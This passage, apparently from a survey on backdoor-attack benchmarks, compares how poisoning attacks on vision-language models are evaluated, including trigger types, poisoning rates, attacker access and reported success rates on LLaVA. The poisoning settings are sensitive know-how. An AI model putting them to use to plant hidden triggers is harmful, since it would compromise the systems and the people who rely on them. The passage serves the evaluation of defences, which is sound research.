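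*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* similarly uses one base model in its main tests, so that differences in architecture and pretraining don't affect the comparison, but runs each existing attack with its original code and settings.

### When equal settings are unfair

A shared setting can suit one attack much better than another. Shadowcast poisons images so that a model confuses two similar concepts. In *BackdoorVLM*, the task was to make the model call a car a banana, and Shadowcast's ASR was 0.0% on both models. *BackdoorVLM* points out that Shadowcast was designed for a different task. The result is fair for the task tested, but it is a poor guide to how well Shadowcast does what it was built for.

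It is reasonable for a benchmark to use the same data augmentation for every attack, but this can favour some triggers. Augmentation makes random changes to training images to help a model generalise. Models usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, but Wu and colleagues found that BadNets was an exception. They think its small patch is vulnerable to augmentation. A trigger that covers the whole image would probably survive the same changes better.

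Adapting attacks to a common task can also change them. SIG was originally a clean-label attack, but in *BackdoorVLM* the attacker also changes the replies paired with the striped images, which makes it dirty-label. BadNets' square becomes a patch of random noise in a different place on each image. These versions are easier to compare with each other than with the original attacks.

A common protocol doesn't give attackers equal access. BackdoorBench lets the attacker control training in WaNet but not in BadNets, so their attack success rates describe different threats. *BackdoorVLM* handles this better by limiting its main comparison to poisoned data and testing two attacks with training control separately. One of these, BadVision, made LLaVA-style models describe the wrong picture 52.7% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same component on images with a noise patch did so 85.6% of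 the time. More access doesn't guarantee a higher score, particularly when an attack keeps a training method designed for another set-up.

New triggers take time to reach a benchmark. Wu and colleagues select classic attacks and recent ones from leading conferences and journals, and someone then has to write reliable code for them. BackdoorBench still covers mainly image classifiers, with language models among its planned extensions. Reese and colleagues list speech models and AI agents among TrojAI's gaps, and BackdoorAgent partly fills the gap for agents. But neither BackdoorBench nor *BackdoorVLM* includes triggers based on conversation length, or on a word in the model's own earlier reply, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack, so a defence can do well on every trigger in these benchmarks without being tested on either kind.

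### What two results need to share

The patch and overlay triggers in *BackdoorVLM* are a useful pair for checking whether two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable. The table uses their LLaVA results for the refusal payload, and its second column gives the recommendation or practice that supports each requirement.

| What to match | Source | Noise patch | Faint overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Li and colleagues recommend common datasets | COCO photographs with generated questions | Same |
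| Base model and training | *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* keeps one base model | LLaVA-1.5-7B, two passes over the data | Same |
| Poisoning rate | Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting it | About 1%, from 200 poisoned samples and 20,000 clean ones | Same |
| Attacker access | Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting the threat model | Can only add data | Same |
| Payload and success check | Chouldechova and colleagues require rates to measure comparable things | One fixed refusal sentence, matched exactly | Same |
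| Clean model's score with the trigger | Shen and colleagues subtract it | Not reported | Not reported |
| Performance without the trigger | Wu and colleagues report it alongside ASR | 75.3 on visual questions | 75.1 |
| Trigger strength | Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing several | 30 × 30 pixels, random position | Whole image, opacity 0.2 |
| **Attack success rate** | | **0.0%** | **97.3%** |

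The missing clean-model score is unlikely to matter here, because a model without a backdoor would almost never produce the attacker's exact refusal sentence. The original LLaVA never did so on ordinary inputs.

Trigger strength is the main difference, and it can't be matched directly. On a 640 × 480 pixel photograph, the patch covers about 0.3% of the image, while the overlay covers all of it. The patch also changes position, and Abad and colleagues' experiments showed how much size and position can matter. The comparison supports only the claim that this overlay worked and this patch did not when each had 200 poisoned samples.

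Another experiment in *BackdoorVLM* shows why the claim has to be that narrow. With the poisoning rate raised to 5%, or about 1,000 samples, the same kind of patch had an ASR of 99.3% for the same payload, which is about what the overlay achieved with a fifth as many samples. The results table doesn't name the model, but its visual question score of 75.2 is in line with LLaVA's.
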